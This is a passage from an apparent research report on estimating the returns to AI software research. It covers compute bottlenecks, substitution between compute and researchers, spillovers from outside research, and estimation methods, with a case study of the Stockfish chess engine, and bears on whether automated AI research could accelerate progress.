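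Ho and Whitfill apply the same correction to their paper-based estimates, reducing them by a factor of three. The median for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and the top of its 90% interval falls from 3.21 to 1.07. Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 does not include this correction because Tadepalli deliberately leaves experimental compute out of the model.

The correction assumes that better software increases the number of AI researchers but not their quality. If the AI systems also became more capable, so that each doubling of efficiency was worth two doublings in the number of researchers, the 0.32 would double to 0.63, which is still too low for acceleration.

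In reality, labs would probably keep buying chips. Suppose all of OpenAI's compute kept growing at 1.3 a year after full automation. AI labour would grow through both extra chips and better software, and the steady growth rate of efficiency would satisfy

g_A = r × (1.3 + 0.33 g_A)

This gives a growth rate of 1.8 a year, or about sixfold annually, compared with threefold before automation. Software would improve much faster, but the rate would level off instead of continuing to rise.

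### Substitutes and complements

Cobb-Douglas is only one possibility. The general measure is the elasticity of substitution, σ. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to staff, a cost-minimising lab raises its ratio of compute to staff by σ%. The constant-elasticity form, of which Cobb-Douglas is the case σ = 1, is

I = (s K^ρ + (1 − s) L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

and both inputs equal 1 at the start.

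If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, so enough AI labour can make up for fixed compute, and in the long run the condition for acceleration is again r > 1. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and fixed compute caps effort however many AI researchers the lab runs. Improvements keep getting harder to find while effort stops rising, so growth eventually slows whatever r is. The only exception is when β is negative, because a constant number of human researchers could then produce accelerating progress by themselves.

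The ceiling can still be high. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives an example with ρ = −0.2, or σ of about 0.83, where unlimited superintelligent labour would speed up software progress about 30-fold. Giving compute and labour equal weights in the formula produces a similar ceiling of 32. Raising compute's weight to 0.67 lowers the ceiling to 7.4, and with that weight and σ = 0.5 it is only 1.5. A lab could therefore have a large but temporary acceleration if compute and labour are mild complements, but almost none if they are strong complements.

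### Estimating substitution from relative prices

Cost shares in one year can't show how labs would respond if one input became abundant. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this from how labs responded to a decade of falling compute prices. Their data cover OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022, DeepMind from 2014 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024.

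A cost-minimising lab with the constant-elasticity form chooses its inputs so that

ln(K/L) = constant + σ ln(w/p)

The slope of compute per employee against the wage relative to the price of compute is therefore an estimate of σ. Suppose wages rise tenfold relative to compute prices. If labs respond by using ten times as much compute per employee, σ is 1 and the cost shares stay the same. If they use a hundred times as much, σ is 2 and compute's share of the budget rises.

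Several of the series are rough. Headcounts come from the commercial database PitchBook and include all staff. Wages come from financial statements for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI's early years, and otherwise from job postings, salary websites and news reports. Compute prices are rental rates, per unit of computing work, for the chips each lab probably used. Research compute is the weakest series. Whitfill and Wu added up the training compute of each lab's notable models and estimated research compute as a third of that total in every year, because the press had reported that ratio for OpenAI's spending in 2024.

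Their first regression, which allowed for permanent differences between labs, gave a σ of 2.58. As compute became much cheaper relative to staff, compute per employee rose more than proportionally. At that value of σ, the two inputs are strong substitutes, so fixed compute would not prevent acceleration.

The second version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the best current models. The relevant input is then the number of such experiments a lab can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute of its main training runs. These experiments have become more expensive even though computing has become cheaper. If the price of compute falls by 30% in a year while the largest run quadruples, an experiment on that scale costs 2.8 times as much. Adding training compute to the regression changed the estimate of σ to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values,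 but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

Whitfill and Wu repeated both regressions with different samples and methods. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Version | σ for raw compute | σ for near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
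| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Using local wages to predict relative prices | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |
| Adjusted compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

The local-wage version guards against the possibility that something else, such as researchers getting better at using compute, raised both their pay and their compute use. Leaving out 2024 guards against the possibility that AI had already done some of the research. Neither changes the conclusion, but the standard errors are probably too small. There are only 27 observations from four labs, and when Whitfill and Wu allowed for uncertainty in the data, the standard error on the main estimate of 2.58 nearly doubled to 0.66.

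Neither version is clearly right. The first has better data, but adding training compute to the regression changed the result, which should not happen if raw compute is the correct input. The second treats experiments more realistically, but the missing data on research compute badly weakens it. Setting research compute to a third of training compute makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every lab in every year. It also puts training compute on both sides of the regression, which probably explains much of the almost perfect fit. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed a lot.

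### The correction for better algorithms

The last row of the table accounts for better algorithms, which the first version omitted. They let researchers run the same experiment with less computation, so the effective price of compute fell faster than rental rates did. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months, the estimate for raw compute drops from 2.58 to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu call the adjusted results qualitatively similar, but this estimate moves from strong substitutes to slightly below the Cobb-Douglas value of 1, about one standard error away. The second version hardly changes, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments and main training runs by the same proportion.

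If the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers is 0.89, fixed compute would eventually stop the acceleration, but with a compute weight of 0.67, the ceiling on effort would be about 28 times the starting level. The result would stay close to the Cobb-Douglas case for a long time.

The correction seems incomplete, though, because it adjusts the price of compute but not the quantity. If algorithms let each chip do more useful work, labs also had more effective compute per employee than the data show. A rough calculation from the two published slopes, assuming that steady trends account for most of the variation, suggests that relative wages grew at about 0.55 a year and compute per employee at about 1.41. A doubling every eight months adds 1.04 to both, which gives a σ of 2.45/1.59, or about 1.5, and would make the inputs substitutes again. Cunningham and colleagues, who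 include Whitfill and Wu, now describe the findings as inconclusive.

### Whether budgets reveal what inputs are worth

Cost shares equal elasticities only if labs can buy as much of each input as they want at the going price. Good researchers are scarce, and a lab that hires too quickly has trouble training and managing new staff, so it may want far more researchers at current pay than it can get. In that case, the last researcher hired is worth more than their salary, and labour's share of the budget understates its importance. Discounts on large chip orders add to this bias by making an extra chip cost less than the average one, so compute's share overstates its importance.

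Suppose a lab's managers believe that doubling the researchers would raise effort by 50% and doubling the compute would raise it by 20%. The elasticities are then 0.58 and 0.26, and scaling them to add up to 1 gives compute a weight of 0.31. With the OpenAI growth rates, this raises r from 0.96 to 1.11 and the fixed-compute figure from 0.32 to 0.77. The error can also be in the opposite direction. A lab waiting for data centres to open may value an extra chip at well above its price. The budget then understates compute's weight, and r is too high.

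Cunningham and colleagues reply that a lab's spending reveals its beliefs about what each input adds, even if the lab doesn't minimise costs. Labs have good reason to form those beliefs carefully, since they spend billions of dollars based on them. But this reply doesn't address shortages, because a lab that can't hire the people it wants will spend less on staff than its beliefs would justify. Randomly assigned compute budgets would be better evidence than spending choices.

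A stronger reply is that only a very large error in the weights would change the conclusion. With the OpenAI growth rates and a Cobb-Douglas form, progress accelerates at fixed compute only if compute's true elasticity is below 0.16, and estimates from the budgets range from 0.59 to 0.75. However, the 0.16 threshold assumes that software improves about threefold a year. If it improves tenfold, the threshold rises to 0.53, and a moderate error in the weights could change the conclusion.

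Budgets also give some evidence that raw compute and staff are not strong complements. If they were, compute's share of spending should have fallen as compute became abundant. With ρ = −0.2, for example, a thousandfold rise in compute per researcher would cut a share of 0.67 to about 0.34. Instead, compute takes most of the research budget at the labs with published figures, and the amounts are still rising fast. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that research and development took most of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026, which is more than the company spent on research compute in all of 2025. This evidence doesn't rule out complementarity between researchers and near-frontier experiments, which have become more expensive.

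### Cheaper experiments

The fixed-compute correction holds the number of chips constant, but Forethought argues that better software could let researchers run more experiments on them, noting that past algorithmic improvements have made experiments and training runs more efficient. If doubling efficiency doubles both the AI workforce and the number of experiments the chips can run, research effort also doubles under constant returns. The condition for acceleration is again r > 1, even if labour and experiments are perfect complements.

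Efficiency gains might reduce the compute needed for experiments more slowly than the compute needed for AI labour. Suppose each 1% gain in efficiency reduces the compute needed per experiment by δ%. In the Cobb-Douglas case, where s is the compute share, progress accelerates if (1 − s + sδ) × r > 1. If the inputs are strong complements, the slower-growing one limits progress, and the condition becomes δ × r > 1. With δ = 0.5 and s = 0.67, r must exceed 1.5 in the first case and 2 in the second.

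The main argument for a low δ is that useful experiments have to keep up with the size of the best models. If a lab uses every gain in efficiency to train a more capable model with the same compute, a full-scale experiment takes as much compute as before. *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports research from the University of Chicago's XLab, which found that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale were roughly those that took the most compute to find and validate.

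A lab with fixed compute could instead stop increasing the capability of its models for a while and use each gain in efficiency to train equally good models with less compute. Full-scale experiments would then need less compute too. The lab could also rely on small experiments. In the model by Whitfill and Wu, researchers who can extrapolate reliably from runs a thousandth of full size can do a thousand times as many experiments. A constant advantage like this doesn't change the condition for acceleration. Extrapolation would help meet that condition only if AI researchers kept getting better at it, so that ever smaller runs were enough.

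The scale-dependence evidence gives a rough value for δ. Pretraining efficiency improved about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier (growth rates of 0.41 and 0.92). If experiments are small and AI labour benefits from the frontier rate, δ is about 0.44. With the paper-based r of 1.89 for language models, the Cobb-Douglas condition gives 1.18, so progress accelerates. Strong complements give 0.83, so progress slows. With the lab-based r of 0.96, the figures are 0.60 and 0.42, so progress slows in both cases.

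## Correcting for research that spills over from other fields and institutions

Language models use residual connections, which came from computer vision. These connections let each layer of a network add its result to what it received from the layer below, instead of replacing it, which makes very deep networks trainable. Neither a count of language-model papers nor a record of one lab's staff and compute includes the research that produced residual connections. Economists call the benefit a group gets from outside research a spillover.

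Developers commonly borrow techniques from elsewhere. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 techniques used to pretrain the open models DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3, along with their predecessors. DeepSeek had introduced only five of the 17 techniques in DeepSeek-V3.

Outside research reaches a lab through four channels. Ideas move from one field of AI to another, as residual connections did. They also move from universities to companies. Academics introduced AdamW, a training algorithm both models use, and FlashAttention, which speeds up a step Transformers repeat constantly. Labs learn from each other by reading papers, studying open models, hiring each other's staff and distilling each other's models. They also draw on hardware and systems research, some of it far from AI. DeepSeek-V3 relies on a method of dividing work inside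 a graphics chip that academics published in 2014.

Papers leave citations that an estimator can follow. Job moves and distillation usually leave none, so a correction based on citations will miss them.

Systems research is also a problem because it may not affect the measure of output. Of Barnett's 36 techniques, 13 do mathematically the same calculation as before, but faster, with less memory or across more chips. Most of these 13 do little directly to reduce the number of arithmetic operations needed to reach a score, so the effort behind them should be counted if software efficiency is measured by training time or price, but not if it is measured by operations.

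### How leaving outsiders out changes r

Suppose progress depends on insiders, whose effort the estimator counts, and outsiders, whose effort the estimator leaves out. If insiders have a weight of w, true effort grows at

g_I = w g_in + (1 − w) g_out

where g_in and g_out are the growth rates of the two groups' effort. Someone who ignores outsiders divides g_A by g_in alone, but the correct value is

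r = g_A / (w g_in + (1 − w) g_out)

If insiders' and outsiders' effort grows at the same rate, leaving outsiders out does not bias the estimate of r, however much insiders borrow from them. The estimate is too low if outsiders' effort grows more slowly than insiders', and too high if it grows faster.

| What the estimator counts | g_in | g_out | w | r from insiders alone | Corrected r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
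| One lab's staff and compute | 1.15 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.96 | 1.52 |
| Published papers | 0.4 | 1.15 | 0.5 | 2.75 | 1.42 |

Both rows assume output growth of 1.1 a year. The 1.15 is OpenAI's growth in effort, based on Ho and Whitfill's figures. The 0.3, the 0.4 and the equal weights are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

In the first row, the outsiders might be academics, who probably add staff and chips more slowly than labs do, so Ho and Whitfill suspect that including them would raise r. Here, r passes 1 once outsiders have a weight of only about 6%.

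In the second row, the estimator counts published research but not the labs' private work, which grows faster. The earlier paper-based estimate for language models implied paper growth of 0.58 a year. With that figure, the correction lowers r from 1.89 to 1.27.

If published research and lab research were the only two inputs, and an estimator measured both correctly, the true r would lie between the two rows' figures, 1.89 based on papers and 0.96 based on labs, with its exact position depending on the weight given to each input.

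Using fixed weights is an assumption. If insiders' and outsiders' work can replace each other, it makes more sense to add the two amounts together. The faster-growing group then gains weight over time, so an estimate of w has to state the date it applies to. Over a three-year period in which lab effort grows about 31-fold and outside effort grows 2.5-fold, r is 1.17 if the two amounts are equal at the start and 2.17 if they are equal at the end.

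Bloom and colleagues argued that spillovers don't undermine the steep fall they found in the productivity of computer chip research, because help from other fields, such as materials science, would make chip research look more productive. This is a good defence of the fall, but spillovers could still bias the estimate of r. Chip research grew at 6.8% a year. If half of the relevant effort had instead grown at 4.3%, the long-run rate they report for American research as a whole, r would be 6.3 instead of 5.1.

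### How economists measure spillovers

The oldest method is the case study. *The Search for R&D Spillovers* (Griliches 1998), a survey first published in 1992, describes Griliches's early study of hybrid corn, which compared the value of the extra corn with the cost of the research and found a return of about 40% a year. A later study of 17 industrial innovations by Edwin Mansfield and colleagues found a median return of 56% to society and 25% to the firm that paid for the research. Critics objected that such studies pick successful inventions, and economists turned to statistical comparisons of many firms.

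Those comparisons rest on a model that Griliches applied to research in 1979. In it, a firm's output depends on its own research and on everyone else's:

Y_i = B X_i^(1−γ) K_i^γ K_a^μ

Here Y_i is the firm's output, X_i its ordinary inputs such as labour and machines, K_i its own accumulated research, and K_a the accumulated research of the whole industry. B is a constant. If one small firm raises its research by 1%, its output rises by γ%. If every firm does so, each firm's output rises by (γ + μ)%, where μ is the spillover.

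Comparing firms within one industry can't reveal μ, because they all draw on the same K_a. Likewise, OpenAI and Anthropic can read the same papers, so comparing their progress in a single year would not show how much those papers contributed. Estimating μ would require many years of data on efficiency and effort, either for several fields of AI or for labs with unequal access to outside research.

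The next problem is deciding how much of the outside research is relevant to each firm. In 1986 Adam Jaffe proposed a measure of closeness based on patents. If T_ik is the share of firm i's patents that fall in technology class k, the closeness of firms i and j is

Σ_k T_ik T_jk / √(Σ_k T_ik² × Σ_k T_jk²)

The closeness of two firms can be measured by the cosine similarity of their patent shares across technology classes, which is 1 for firms with identical shares and 0 for firms with no classes in common. Each outside firm's research is then weighted by its closeness. For AI, the shares could come from papers instead. If 80% of a lab's papers are on language and 20% on vision, and a university group has the opposite proportions, their closeness is 0.32/0.68, or 0.47.

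This measure would assign zero closeness to a lab that published only on language and a group that published only on vision, so it could miss the spillover from residual connections entirely. A later version, which treats two patent classes as related when the same firms often patent in both, would handle that case better. Both versions need papers that reflect what a lab works on, and a secretive lab's papers may not.

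Outside research can also harm a firm if it comes from a competitor that takes away its customers. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated the two effects for 705 American firms. They measured closeness in technology by patents and closeness in the market by the industries in which firms made their sales. A firm should mostly benefit from research by firms that use similar technology but sell to different customers, and mostly be harmed by research by firms that use different technology to sell to the same customers.

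They also had to account for rising demand, which can lead firms to raise their research together and could be the real cause of their success. To do this, they used changes in state and federal tax credits, which alter what other firms spend on research for reasons unrelated to demand. They found that research brought society at least twice as much as it brought the firm that did it. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, repeated the analysis with 1,985 firms and data up to 2015.

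| | Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen | Lucking and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in output from 1% more of the firm's own research | 0.043% | 0.015% |
| Rise in output from 1% more outside research | 0.191% | 0.236% |
| Yearly return to society | 55% | 58% |
| Yearly return to the firm | 21% | 14% |

The first two rows show that outside research can matter a great deal, but they don't supply a value of w for AI. A firm's own research accounts for 18% of the combined effect in the earlier study and 6% in the later one. Using those shares as w in the first worked case would give an r of 2.4 or 3.1. But a typical firm in these samples does very little research compared with the amount it can borrow from others, while a leading AI lab does a substantial part of its field's research. The elasticities also describe sales, not software efficiency.

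The returns in the last two rows are not values of r either. A return of 58% means an extra dollar of accumulated research adds 58 cents to yearly output. Lucking and colleagues found that this return was about the same in 2015 as in 1985, and show that a steady return is compatible with a Jones law in which improvements keep getting harder to find. Innovation Growth Lab's review *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026) puts the gross return on non-defence public research at 140% to 210%, which is also not a value of r.

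Repeating the tax-credit design in AI would take an event that changed outside research for reasons unrelated to AI progress. A government grant of computing time to some universities but not others might work. Without such an event, correlations could overstate or understate the effect of outside research. When Lucking and colleagues used the tax credits in their estimates, the effect of outside research on firms' market value fell from 0.32 to 0.10, while its effect on productivity rose from 0.24 to 0.29. The small number of frontier labs is an even bigger obstacle, because the statistical methods that worked for 1,985 firms can't work for a handful of labs.

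### Corrections available for machine learning

The simplest correction is to count research in neighbouring fields too. In Bloom and colleagues' data on crops, research on better corn seed grew at 7.8% a year between 1969 and 2009, but seed research and crop protection research combined grew at only 4.2%. Dividing the same growth in yields by the lower rate gives an r almost twice as high. For cotton, the broader measure grew at 1.3% a year rather than 5.9%, which makes r 4.5 times as high.

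Adding a whole field assumes that all of its research is relevant. For chips, Bloom and colleagues tried a more careful version that weighted each firm's research by the share of its patents in semiconductors. Intel's share fell from 75% in 1970 to 8% in 2010, so a fixed weight would have been badly wrong.

In AI, whether this correction raises or lowers the estimate depends on how fast the neighbouring field is growing. Computer vision papers seem to have grown at about 0.73 a year, faster than the 0.58 for language models, so giving vision a weight of 20% lowers the language-model estimate from 1.89 to about 1.80. Giving the same weight to an older field growing at 0.1 a year would raise the estimate to about 2.27.

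The weights could come from citations. If 20% of the references in language-model papers are to computer vision papers, vision could get a weight of 20%. This is better than a guess, but references don't correspond closely to use. Researchers often cite a method because their own performs better. They also stop citing methods that have become standard, so someone who cites the Transformer paper needn't cite the vision paper behind its residual connections. Barnett also warns that developers tend to cite work from their own organisations. That bias makes w too high and the correction too small.

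The most direct approach is to trace the techniques in current models to the people who introduced them. Of the 36 techniques in Barnett's catalogue, academics introduced 7 and companies introduced 29. Academics introduced 4 of the 10 techniques from before 2020 but only 3 of the 26 since. The numbers are small, but they fit the other evidence that research has moved into companies.

The catalogue attributes five of DeepSeek-V3's techniques to DeepSeek, nine to other companies and three to academics, which is enough for a rough calculation. This calculation weights every technique equally and assumes that all companies' effort grows at 1.15 a year and academics' effort at the illustrative 0.3. Total effort then grows at 1.00 a year, and r is 1.10. This is well below the 1.52 in the first worked case because DeepSeek borrowed mostly from other companies, whose effort is assumed to grow as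 fast as its own.

Equal weights are hard to defend, since they give the Transformer the same importance as a better schedule for passing data between chips. Barnett acknowledges that the catalogue also ignores the earlier research on which each technique was built. It includes the Transformer but not residual connections, the example this section began with. This probably understates the share from other fields and from academics. The catalogue also leaves out post-training and everything that closed labs keep secret, and including the secrets would raise the companies' share.

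Barnett's data also provide a measure of effort that doesn't depend on where the research took place. Among techniques that needed more than a negligible amount of compute, the compute used in the original experiments grew 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4), a growth rate of 0.93. If developers adopted new techniques at a steady pace and compute were the only input, r would be 1.1/0.93, or 1.18. The uncertainty in compute growth alone gives a range for r of 0.90 to 1.77. These figures cover only published experiments. If failed experiments took up a growing share of compute, true effort grew faster and r is lower.

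### Whether outside ideas work at frontier scale

All of these corrections assume that labs can use what outsiders discover. Ho and Whitfill note the counterargument that ideas from outside the major companies may be much less useful, because nobody knows whether they will work at the scale of a frontier model. XLab found that the improvements most useful at large scale took the most compute to discover, which is consistent with this counterargument.

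The catalogue gives some evidence against a strong form of this objection. Barnett calculates that about half of the techniques would still have been possible if nobody had used more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or more than eight H100 chips. The Transformer is the clearest known case of a method that becomes more valuable with scale, yet the experiments in the original paper ran on a single machine with eight older chips. Its inventors worked at a company, but many universities could have afforded the experiments.

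But the catalogue contains only techniques that survived, so it can't show how often labs tried outside ideas and abandoned them, which is what the objection is about. Adopting an idea can also take a lot of compute. DeepSeek's own tests of fill-in-the-middle, which trains a model to complete a gap in a text, used about a third more compute than the original experiments. Its work on predicting several tokens at once used a little under half as much compute as the paper it drew on. This testing is already part of a lab's own effort, so it counts towards insiders' weight, not outsiders'.

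A constant failure rate lowers outsiders' weight but not the growth rate of their useful work. In the first worked case, reducing outsiders' weight from 50% to 10% lowers the corrected r from 1.52 to 1.03. The objection can therefore remove most of the correction, though r stays slightly above the threshold.

A failure rate that rises over time would instead slow the growth of useful outside effort. If the share of outside ideas that work at frontier scale halves every three years, that growth falls from 0.3 to 0.07 a year. With equal weights, r rises to 1.80, because total effort grows even more slowly than the effort in the lab's own records. This is plausible, because if Barnett's trends continue to 2028, the median new technique will need hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s, which is more than most academics can use. But outsiders' weight would probably fall at the same time, which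 would bring r back down.

### One lab's returns and the whole field's

Progress in software efficiency is usually measured across many labs' models, so dividing it by the growth in one lab's research effort can produce a large error, as it does for chips. Counting only the research relevant to chips, Bloom and colleagues found that effort grew at 4.8% a year across the industry and 13.6% at Intel. With chip density growing at 35% a year, r is 7.3 using the industry's effort but only 2.6 using Intel's. Intel accounted for just 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971, so much of the later growth in its effort was a gain in share. An estimate based on OpenAI is too low for the same reason if OpenAI's effort has grown faster than the field's.

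A forecaster also has to decide whose research AI will speed up. If AI systems become available to every lab and university, effort rises everywhere and the field's r applies. If one lab automates its research and others don't, only the insiders' effort rises, and progress accelerates only if w × r is above 1.

In the first worked case, w × r is 0.5 × 1.52, or 0.76. This is lower than the uncorrected estimate of 0.96, even though the correction raised r itself. The same thing happens whenever outside effort has been growing, as a little algebra shows:

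w × r = g_A / (g_in + ((1 − w)/w) g_out)

The denominator is always larger than g_in, so the result is smaller than g_A/g_in. With spillovers, some of the progress credited to the lab came from outsiders, whose work the lab can't count on speeding up. With the DeepSeek weights, the field's r is 1.10, but w × r for DeepSeek alone is only 0.32.

These single-lab figures assume that nothing inside the lab can replace outside research. That seems too strong for a lab with very many AI researchers, who could do their own work on computer vision or training algorithms. If they could replace outsiders completely, the lab's own effort would soon far exceed everyone else's, w would approach 1, and the field's r would again set the threshold. Hardware research would be harder to replace because it needs factories and physical tests. The value for a lone lab probably lies between the two extremes, which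 are 0.76 and 1.52 in the first worked case.

If the lab also had a fixed number of chips, the Cobb-Douglas correction would divide each of these figures by three, and even the 1.52 would fall to about 0.5.

### Time lags and double counting

Outside research can take years to reach a lab. For the 12 techniques in DeepSeek-V3 that came from elsewhere, the gap between first publication and the model's release ranged from eight months to almost eleven years, with a median of about three years. These gaps overstate the delay in adoption because labs had already used some of the techniques in earlier models.

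A lag doesn't bias the estimate if outside effort grows at a constant rate, because the earlier rate is the same as the current one. When growth changes, the estimator should use the earlier rate. Suppose academic effort grew at 0.5 a year until 2021 and 0.1 a year afterwards, and results take three years to reach labs. Progress between 2021 and 2024 then depends on the academic growth rate of 0.5. If lab effort grew at 1.15 a year and lab and academic effort have equal weights, r is 1.33. Using the academic growth rate from 2021 to 2024 would overestimate r at 1.76.

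Lab employees write some of the published papers, so adding a paper count to a lab's staff and compute includes their work twice. If lab-written papers are a growing share of the total, the count meant to measure outside research grows too fast and the estimate of r is too low. Removing papers with an author from the lab largely solves this, but it also discards university researchers' contributions to joint papers.

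Researchers who move from a university to a lab cause a related error, because they add to the lab's headcount but not to the field's. A field-level estimate has to subtract them from academia in the year they leave, or it will overstate growth in effort and make r too low. It also has to count the increase in compute available to them, which is a real increase in effort, or it will make the opposite error.

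Hardware research is the easiest outside input to count twice. Griliches distinguishes ideas that one industry borrows from another from products that it buys for less than they are worth. Computers improved faster than official price indices recorded, so industries that bought many of them seemed to gain from computer makers' research. Griliches treats this as an error in measuring purchases, not a true spillover. Better AI chips raise a lab's experimental compute, and a compute series measured in operations already includes that gain. Adding the chip designers' research as another input would count it again. The only hardware research that belongs in the outside term is ideas that labs borrow rather than buy, such as new ways of arranging a calculation on a chip.

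## Choosing an estimation method and allowing for measurement error

There are several ways to estimate r from a series for efficiency and a series for effort. Erdil and colleagues compare four, which differ mainly in how much data they need.

| Method | What it needs | Signs that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Growth ratio | Average growth rates of efficiency and effort | Efficiency growth is speeding up or slowing down |
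| Log-linear regression | Many short periods, with efficiency rising in each one | Efficiency and effort follow nearly the same trend, or efficiency sometimes falls |
| Maximum likelihood | Many observations and a realistic model of the noise | r changes a lot under a different noise model |
| Bayesian updating | As little as one growth rate, plus a prior (probabilities assigned before seeing the data) | r changes a lot under a different prior |

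The Jones law has three unknowns, λ, β and θ. Solving for them requires growth rates from at least three periods, or at least four to allow for even the simplest kind of noise. Yearly lab records that begin in late 2022 barely provide that many, so lab-based estimates have relied on the growth ratio.

### Growth ratios and regressions

The growth ratio is exact under balanced growth, and elsewhere its error has a simple form. Let s be the yearly change in the logarithm of g_A, so that s is positive when progress is speeding up. Rearranging an equation from Cunningham and colleagues gives

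g_A / g_I = r − s / (β g_I)

The ratio is therefore too low when progress is speeding up and too high when it is slowing down. For example, the ratio overstates r by 0.4 if β is 0.5, effort grows at 0.5 a year, and the growth rate of efficiency falls by about 10% a year.

A regression uses the changes in growth that the ratio ignores. It fits the logarithm of the law to many periods:

ln g_A = ln θ − β ln A + λ ln I + noise

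Three invented readings without noise show how this separates the exponents.

| Efficiency | Effort | Growth rate of efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 16 | 2 | 0.4 |

Between the first and second readings, effort doubled, efficiency quadrupled and growth stayed the same. That gives an r of 2 but leaves λ and β unknown. Between the second and third readings, effort stayed at 2, efficiency quadrupled again and growth halved, so β is 0.5 and λ is 1. If effort had doubled again as well, growth would have stayed at 0.8 and the third reading would have added no information.

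A regression can therefore separate the exponents only if effort sometimes departs from its trend. Erdil and colleagues give a rule of thumb for this problem, which statisticians call collinearity. If the logarithms of efficiency and effort have a correlation of ρ, n observations separate λ from β about as well as n(1 − ρ²) observations would with no correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, 100 observations are equivalent to about 19.

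The method also fails whenever measured efficiency does not grow, because it takes the logarithm of that growth, and zero and negative numbers have no logarithm. Using longer periods avoids this but averages away the changes in effort that the regression depends on.

### The Stockfish chess engine

Stockfish is an open-source chess program that its developers have improved continuously since 2013. They propose changes, and a shared network of computers plays test games to find which ones make the program stronger. Erdil and colleagues measured effort by the number of tests completed each day, and they used 255 measurements of the program's strength. No field of machine learning has public data this detailed.

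Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and the gap between two players' ratings predicts their results against each other. To convert a gain of ΔE points into efficiency, Erdil and colleagues used exp(ΔE/143), based on how much stronger Stockfish plays when it has more computing time. A gain of 99 points therefore counts as a doubling of efficiency. Because r is proportional to the growth in ln A, every estimate of r for Stockfish would be about a fifth higher if a doubling of computing time were worth 82 points instead of 99.

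Efficiency grew at 55% a year and the number of tests at 23%, so the ratio of the two growth rates is 2.4. Maximum likelihood gives 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

Maximum likelihood starts from a version of the Jones law that includes random variation and finds the exponents and noise settings that make the observed record most probable. For Stockfish, the noise had to include occasional large jumps, because the developers added a neural network in 2020 and the program suddenly became much stronger. The best fit has λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48.

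The two methods disagree because Stockfish was far from balanced growth. If r is 0.83 and effort grows at 0.23 a year, efficiency should eventually grow at 0.19 a year, well below the actual average of 0.55. In a simplified calculation with the fitted exponents, ten years of smooth growth in effort and no noise, efficiency growth falls from about 1.6 a year to 0.3. If the number of tests had never risen, efficiency would still have grown at about 0.46 a year. The growth ratio divides the whole 0.55 by the growth in testing, even though that growth accounts for only a small part of it.

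### Yearly and cumulative effort

Stockfish also shows the difference between yearly and cumulative effort. Under the Jones law, A^β rises in proportion to the running total of I^λ, so the level of efficiency depends on all the research done so far. A project that runs the same number of tests every year has no growth in yearly effort, but its running total doubles between the end of the first year and the end of the second.

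In the simplified Stockfish calculation, we can measure cumulative effort by adding up I^λ over time, including the earlier work implied by the starting level of efficiency, and raising the total to the power 1/λ to get back to units of effort. Measured this way, cumulative effort grew at 0.67 a year, not 0.23. Dividing 0.55 by 0.67 gives 0.82, almost exactly the maximum-likelihood estimate.

Using a running total of research effort makes no difference to the estimate once effort has grown exponentially for a long time. It matters most for young projects and after sudden changes in funding. An estimator who uses a running total also has to decide when it begins, because leaving out work from before the records start makes the total grow too fast and the estimate of r too low.

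### How far to trust the chess result

Epoch AI gives the chess result more weight than its estimates for other kinds of software because the chess data are better, and it calls the result weak evidence against an accelerating feedback loop. The standard error implies a 95% interval of about 0.53 to 1.12 for r, so r could be on either side of the threshold.

There is modest evidence that testing drives progress at all. Erdil and colleagues fitted two models to the first 80% of the record, one with λ free and one with λ fixed at zero, and used both to predict the rest. The later data were about 16 times as probable under the model with λ free as under the other. They chose the 80% cut-off so that the first part would include the 2020 jump.

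Other forecasts already depend on the estimate from this one program. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, loosely bases its central value for software research on the Stockfish λ of about 0.4. It multiplies this by 0.35 to allow for research labour growing less than proportionally with spending, which gives 0.14.

### Updating on a single growth rate

For computer vision, the only output figure is an average growth rate over ten years. We can use Bayesian updating with that single figure, but not regression or maximum likelihood. Bayesian updating starts from a prior and shifts probability towards the values that best predict the observed growth rate.

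Suppose r must be 0.5, 1, 2 or 4, growth was balanced, and effort grew at 0.64 a year, as the number of computer vision authors did. Each value of r then predicts a growth rate for efficiency. The observed rate was 0.92, and random variation has a standard deviation of 0.3.

| r | Predicted growth | Equal prior | After updating | Prior favouring 2 | After updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 25% | 11% | 17% | 6% |
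| 1 | 0.64 | 25% | 51% | 17% | 29% |
| 2 | 1.28 | 25% | 38% | 50% | 65% |
| 4 | 2.56 | 25% | under 1% | 17% | under 1% |

One observation almost rules out an r of 4 under either prior, because an r of 4 predicts far more progress than was observed. It is much weaker evidence for distinguishing an r of 1 from an r of 2, so that choice depends mostly on the prior. The probability that r is above 1 is 38% under one prior and 65% under the other.

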